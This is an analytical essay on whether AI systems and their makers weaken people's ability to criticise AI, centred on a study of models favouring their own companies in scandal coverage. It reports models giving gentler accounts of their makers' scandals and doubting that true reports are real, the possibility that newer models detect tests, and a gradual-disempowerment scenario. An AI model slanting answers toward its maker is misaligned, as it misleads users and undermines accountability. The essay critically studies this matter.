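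The evidence that models impose a single meaning is mixed. When researchers had a panel of models apply a principle about humanity's benefit, the models disagreed in 85 per cent of the scenarios. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* takes this as a sign that each model makes its own moral choice, but adds that agreement might be more troubling because it would create a false consensus. The objection to letting models decide holds whether they agree or disagree, but the prediction that one meaning will replace the others has the same weakness as Marcuse's theory if both results count in its favour.

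### Effects that build up over time

A single chatbot answer rarely changes a language, but *Technohybridism* describes how many answers together might, through a process it calls recursive semantic normalisation. A model generates a phrase, people select and reuse it, and an institution may then keep it in a template or a set of rules. The phrase becomes part of the language people then encounter, whether or not anyone trains a new model on it. In the paper's example, teachers adopt a chatbot's wording for feedback and put it in their marking criteria, and students then lose marks for writing differently.

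This process could affect complaints about AI. Suppose chatbots usually suggest the phrase "unexpected output" for a false statement about a real person, and a regulator copies it onto its complaint form. A person whom a chatbot falsely called a fraudster would then have to report an "unexpected output". Once people use the phrase in speech, listeners treat it as the speaker's own and forget that a company's product supplied it. *Technohybridism* calls this "provenance laundering".

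The theory is easier to test than most in this field because it states what would count against it, such as language changing just as much where few people use AI, or the borrowed phrases not lasting. The paper rates the existing evidence as plentiful for changes in vocabulary, but its entry for changes in the distinctions people draw and the conclusions they think follow reads "None yet; hypothesis".

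*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI systems produce and spread most ideas. Until now, ideas have needed people to pass them on. An ideology could still do great harm, but one that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. Ideas that AI systems write, choose and pass on to one another would not face that limit, and they could change faster than people could learn to recognise their dangers. Companies that profit from replacing workers would also have more money to spend on influencing governments and public opinion.

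Human culture might flourish while this happened. Kulveit and colleagues compare it with the cultures of Indigenous peoples in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence on the states around them. Criticism of AI might likewise be easy to find but make no difference.

Their early example of a pattern that AI helps to spread is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies can now reproduce the character after a few lines of prompting. But journalists wrote about Sydney, and companies changed their models to suppress it, so in this case the pattern attracted criticism rather than preventing it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such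 scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress has been very fast, but that doesn't show that people lose influence over culture as AI improves.

### How chatbots discuss their makers' scandals

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It tested whether AI models are lenient towards the companies that made them, using 206 negative news stories about seven companies. Finke and Casper searched two years of *New York Times* articles and popular links from Hacker News, a technology news site, and used an AI model to pick out the stories most likely to damage a company. They then added some stories that experts suggested and a few more about the two Chinese companies, which had little coverage.

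They then questioned 21 models, three from each company, using 25 prompt templates. Some templates asked for a summary or asked whether the story left out anything important. In others, the user wondered whether to boycott the company, or said she worked there and asked if the story was a reason to leave. AI judges scored each answer from 1 to 5 on tone, content and completeness, and the researchers averaged the three scores.

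Some companies have worse scandals than others, and some models are more critical overall. Finke and Casper therefore tested whether each company's models treated it more favourably than expected, given how those models treated other companies and how other companies' models treated the same stories. They published their hypotheses and methods before running the test.

| Company | Estimated favour towards itself | 95% confidence interval |
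|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

There is strong evidence of favour for the first four companies and none for the other three. A value of 1 would mean that a company's models always gave the most favourable answers possible about it and the least favourable about everyone else. xAI's figure of about 0.15 would result, for example, if its model, Grok, averaged 3.6 on stories about xAI and 3.0 on stories about other companies, while other companies' models averaged 3.0 on both. The gap of 0.6 is 15 per cent of the four points between the bottom and top of the scale.

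The number does not mean that 15 per cent of Grok's answers were biased. Finke and Casper think it understates the effect, because a chatbot that scored near 1 would be too obviously biased for anyone to use.

They chose their examples from the most favourable answers. One user shared a blog post reporting that Grok had consulted Elon Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza, and asked whether to change how she dealt with xAI. Grok recommended no changes and described the company's response as a "net positive". Another user shared a post by a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem, and Claude's advice included "Keep your subscription."

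A keyword search also found signs of doubt about whether a story was real in 22 per cent of the answers Anthropic's models gave about Anthropic, compared with 9 per cent of their answers about other companies. This could matter more to a critic than a soothing tone, since a reader who thinks a true report may be fake has no reason to consider what it says. Some of the events happened after a model's training ended, but Finke and Casper found that allowing for this hardly changed the results.

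### Possible causes and a gap in the test

Finke and Casper cannot tell why the four companies' models behave like this. A company might have trained them to protect its reputation. Anthropic, for instance, asks Claude in its published principles to be "quite cautious" about causing harm to Anthropic, including to its reputation. A company could also have caused the favouritism by accident, by training its models on text by employees, who may think better of the company than other people do. Or a model might have developed a tendency to protect its maker without anyone training it to. More than one of these explanations could be true, and any of them could contribute to epistemic capture.

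For each of the four companies, the newest model tested was the least partial. This may mean that the problem is shrinking, or that newer models are better at recognising a test. Claude did suggest in some answers that the user might be testing whether it would accept a fabricated story.

Finke and Casper reached the models through a service for software developers, and the chatbots that the public uses can behave differently. In *Relative Bias*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2025) put sensitive questions about Meta to several systems. Meta's own chatbot was more evasive than the others, but the Llama 4 model on which Meta had built it was not. So Finke and Casper's finding that the models did not favour Meta may not hold for the product most people would use. Arbabi and Kerschbaum also found that DeepSeek's R1 model was evasive about sensitive Chinese topics on DeepSeek's website but not when Amazon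 hosted it. Abiri and Towfigh want the law to regulate how companies train models, but a rule about training data might miss whatever a company adds afterwards.

Neither study included readers, so neither can show that anyone became less able to criticise a company. Someone who knows that Musk owns xAI may discount Grok's answers about it, just as Americans resisted ChatGPT's economic arguments after reading that it favoured the other party. Two of the Claude models sometimes encouraged this by adding that Anthropic had made them and that the user should be sceptical, but no other model in the test did. Most users will not see such a warning, and a slant this small is very hard to notice in a single conversation.

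### Money, data and the language of policy

AI companies can also influence what researchers study. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that industry funded 0.6 per cent of papers at leading AI conferences in 1998 and 9 per cent in 2022. It also finds that researchers cite papers funded by the largest technology companies more often. But public and non-profit bodies are still the main funders, and industry's share fell somewhat after 2020. A company might also influence a field without funding papers, for example by hiring the people who would have written them.

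Frequent citation is weak evidence of capture, because well-funded research may be more useful. The share of papers with industry funding also can't show whether that funding reduced criticism. Testing this would require comparing what researchers wrote about a company before and after it began paying them, or comparing funded researchers with similar ones who had applied and been turned down.

Control of data may be a bigger obstacle. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that the companies regulators might want to restrain also generate and control the data needed to study their products. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, for instance, depended on Anthropic's records. Outsiders can question a chatbot, as Finke and Casper did, but they can't see what it has told millions of other people. A postmaster who suspected a bug had much the same problem,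 since the records that could have confirmed it belonged to the Post Office and its supplier.

There is less evidence about the language of AI policy. Li's study of digital trade rules, and Bietti and Bellon's argument about agencies' dependence on AI companies, suggest how the words companies use could end up in law. But no single group seems to have settled what the main words mean. For example, President Trump has issued orders demanding AI "free from ideological bias", while many academics use "bias" to mean unfair treatment of women and minorities.

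Critics can also use a company's own words to criticise it. OpenAI's published rules forbid its models to steer users, which includes "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". Anyone who thinks ChatGPT is too favourable to OpenAI can therefore accuse the company of breaking its own rules. Unlike Bybee's definition of torture, OpenAI's definition of steering gives critics a better word than they might have found themselves.

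### Plenty of critics

Criticism of AI doesn't look rare. Finke and Casper easily found damaging stories about American AI companies in a major newspaper, and Americans mostly voted against data centres in local votes in November 2026. Some warnings come from inside the industry. The three people who proposed the idea of generative hermeneutical ignorance all worked at least partly for Google. Marchal, Chan and their colleagues, who also all worked at least partly for Google, warn in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) that reliance on AI could erode people's skills and that human experts could stop reviewing the knowledge AI produces.

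Google could still be shaping the criticism by publishing it, and it would be worth checking whether the company's researchers avoid certain subjects. But the claim of capture becomes untestable again if both silence and criticism count as evidence for it.

The votes are weaker evidence about chatbots than they may seem, because people can criticise visible faults loudly while hardly criticising hidden ones. A person can object to a data centre's noise, or to its demand for water and electricity, in words she already knows. But the favour that Finke and Casper found appears only when somebody compares thousands of answers. Each of the women in Ithaca had at least noticed something wrong before they compared their experiences, whereas a user who gets a slightly gentle account of a scandal may not notice anything wrong.

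Chatbots can also make criticism easier. Someone who distrusts Grok about xAI can give the same article to another company's model. A chatbot could also list likely objections to its own maker, much as the assistant that argued against social media gave some writers new objections. Kay and colleagues suggest using AI to generate interpretive resources for marginalised groups, which might include a name for an experience like Carmita Wood's. This is only a proposal. A chatbot is probably best at supplying names that already exist, so it would have helped Wendy Sanford, whose condition already had a name, more easily than Wood.

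*Technohybridism* cites research on consumer complaints to a US federal agency, which found that the use of AI writing tools levelled off at a slightly higher rate in areas where people had less education. A chatbot may enable someone who has never learned to write an official letter to make a complaint, even if it sounds like everybody else's.

### Which steps the evidence reaches

The table shows how far the evidence for each claim goes along the five steps from exposure to capture. "Exposure" here means only that AI systems produce the relevant material and that people could plausibly encounter it. Few of the studies compare people who encounter a lot of it with people who encounter little.

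| Claim | Furthest step with evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Generative hermeneutical ignorance | Exposure | Examples of pictures and text that misrepresent groups |
| Ambiguity collapse | Exposure | Institutions using models to apply contested words |
| Epistemic subordination | Exposure | Stereotypes about dialects and worse performance in some languages |
| Recursive semantic normalisation | Adoption of terms, with some short-term changes of belief | Vocabulary in podcasts, and experiments with writing assistants |
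| The cultural part of gradual disempowerment | Exposure | The growing amount of AI text; the rest is a forecast |
| Models favouring their makers | Exposure | Answers to Finke and Casper's test questions |

This evidence doesn't show whether anyone has lost the ability to criticise AI or its makers, because none of the studies measured it. The experiment with a slanted writing assistant came closest, but it was about social media.

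A better test could use Finke and Casper's stories. Researchers could randomly give some people Grok's account of a story about xAI and others an account by another company's model, then ask everyone what xAI had done wrong. If Grok's readers listed fewer faults, the researchers could explain the missing ones and see who understood them. Most readers would probably understand immediately. The test would provide little evidence about the stronger claims unless the same people got their news this way for months.

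### Judges who have learned from AI

Finke and Casper used AI models to score the answers and found no sign that these judges favoured their own makers. But their check could not reveal a bias that all the judges shared. If every model were too favourable to AI companies in general, the judges' scores would not show it and the comparison between companies would look the same. The method in *Relative Bias* has the same limit, because it measures only how far one model departs from the rest.

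AI companies already use human judges to correct their models. In a common training method, people say which of a model's answers they prefer, and the company adjusts the model to give more answers like those. This corrects the model only to the extent that people's judgement is independent of it. Their ratings are already an imperfect guide, since Claude's users liked some conversations that might have misled them. AI may not have caused these preferences, since people enjoyed flattery long before chatbots existed.

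It could come to cause them, though. *Technohybridism* suggests that people come to find wording appropriate as it becomes familiar. Someone who has read thousands of chatbot answers might come to expect a calm list of considerations on each side, and give a low rating to an answer that bluntly accuses a company of lying. If the company trains its next model on their ratings, that model will make fewer blunt accusations. Their approval will then look like independent evidence that the model is right to avoid such accusations, even though earlier chatbots helped shape their judgement.

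The paper has no measurements of this influence, which is unlikely to be total. A rater also has friends, a job and perhaps her own complaint against the company, such as an unpaid refund. Like Alan Bates, she needs only some standards from outside the system to criticise it.

Researchers could ask daily chatbot users and people who rarely use chatbots to rate the same answers about an AI company's scandal. A difference would be hard to interpret, because some people avoid chatbots out of dislike for the companies. Randomly assigning some regular users to stop using chatbots for a few months would solve that problem, but habits of judgement may take longer than that to fade. People who have read very little AI writing would make a better comparison group, but they will be harder to find as more of what everyone reads comes from AI.
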